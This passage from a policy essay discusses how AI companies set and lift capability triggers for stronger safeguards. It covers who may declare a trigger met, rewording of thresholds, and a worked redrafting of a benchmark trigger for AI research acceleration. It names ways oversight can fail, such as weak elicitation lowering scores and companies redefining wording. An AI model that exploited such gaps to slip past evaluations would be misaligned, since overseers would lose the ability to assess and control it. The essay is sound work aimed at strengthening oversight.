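A company also needs a rule for lifting the safeguards. If one trigger is enough to start them, the company should have to show that the model is clear of all three before lifting them. Otherwise it could keep looking until it found one reassuring measure and lift the safeguards on that basis. This requirement makes false alarms last longer, so the rule should set a deadline for the review.

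### Who judges

Under the published terms of the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, the panel could verify a declaration of AGI by OpenAI but could not make one itself. This protected Microsoft, because the panel could have stopped a false declaration. A safety trigger needs a panel that can declare the trigger met without waiting for the company, because the trigger places a burden on the company and the main worry is that the company will say nothing.

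No leading company has given outsiders that power, though some now let them work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first on-site assessors, working under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They evaluate the company's safeguards and monitoring and the alignment of its models, which mostly checks the "then" part of a commitment.

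Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports are fairly strict about independence. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its survival shouldn't depend entirely on work for AI companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see everything that Anthropic can legally share and have 30 days to comment. But Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations do this work. Few people are qualified, and they often have friends or former colleagues at the companies.

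Painter has a more basic worry, which is that companies may publish detailed test results that nobody outside the company reads closely. More reviewers would help, even if they had no formal powers. A modest first step would be to let the reviewer declare a trigger provisionally met, which would start the lighter safeguards while the company prepared its reply. A mistaken reviewer could then cause some delay and expense but could not stop the company's work.

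### Changing the wording as a trigger comes near

A company can escape a trigger by rewriting it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, but there is no waiting period. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy ultimately depends on trust in the company, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

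Forbidding changes would be worse, because a company that couldn't correct its early guesses would be stuck with false alarms and gaps. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and some of the revisions strengthened it. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews.

A better rule would let stricter wording take effect at once and apply looser wording only to models whose training starts after the change. A change that only adds conditions, such as Anthropic's July revision of the acceleration route, is easy to classify as stricter or looser. The company's May rewrite of its threshold for new kinds of weapon is harder to classify because it is probably stricter for some models but not others. In such cases, the company could report for a year whether each model meets the old wording as well as the new. This would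 take little effort and would let readers see whether the change had made any difference.

Companies can also write in advance the exception they expect to need. Painter describes an escape clause from the early proposals for a developer who believes that the risk from everyone's AI is already intolerable and that stopping alone would make it worse. The developer may continue, but must tell the authorities, call for the state to intervene, and be open with its staff and the public. A company that used the clause would have to admit there was an emergency, an admission it can avoid if it quietly changes a definition instead.

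### Redrafting "scores 80% on benchmark X"

Suppose that a company worries about a sharp acceleration of AI research and starts with this wording:

*We will apply stronger safeguards once a model scores 80% on benchmark X.*

X is a public coding benchmark on which the three invented systems score 98, 92 and 72. The trigger correctly fires for the uneven general system, but it also fires for the narrow system, which is a false alarm, and it misses the even general system.

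The company then names the harm and uses the score only to start a review:

*We will apply stronger safeguards once a model could double the pace of our AI research. A score of 80% on X starts a review.*

Naming the harm removes the false alarm, because reviewers clear the narrow system once they see that it can do little except write code. The uneven system goes through the same review and sets off the trigger. But the even system still scores 72 on X, so nobody reviews it and its danger is missed.

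Next, the company replaces X with tests of the skills that the harm requires:

*We will treat a model as able to do this if it scores above 70 on coding, running experiments, finding faults and analysing results. One unchanged model must take all the tests, on unpublished tasks.*

This version drops choosing what to study from the list because the company's researchers can do it. Both general systems set off the trigger, and the narrow system no longer does. But if weak elicitation lowers each test score by five points, the even system's scores on the four skills fall to between 66 and 69, and it again doesn't set off the trigger.

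An early warning level deals with that:

*If a model scores above 60 on all four, we will tighten security, log its work and run a full trial. These measures stay until we can show that it is below the threshold.*

The even system now sets off the early level despite weak elicitation. The uneven system is far above that level, and the narrow system is still far below it. The drawback is that any harmless model scoring in the sixties will get tighter security and a trial it didn't need.

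The company adds a second route, in case the tests are wrong:

*The threshold is also met if our research has doubled its pace and AI is a substantial cause, whatever any model scores.*

This gives the trigger another way to catch either general system. It also covers the case where the narrow system turns out to be dangerous. If a program that only writes code doubled the pace of research, the safeguards would apply, as they should.

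The last additions concern people:

*An outside reviewer keeps the tasks and may declare the early level met. Looser wording applies only to models whose training starts after we publish it.*

These terms do not change the results for any of the three systems, but they prevent the company from altering those results by testing badly or redefining a word. The new trigger is much longer than the original and will cause more false alarms. It will still miss a model that speeds up research through an unlisted skill until the pace of work shows the effect. To get an earlier hint, the company could run an extra round of open-ended tests whenever pretraining loss falls unusually fast.
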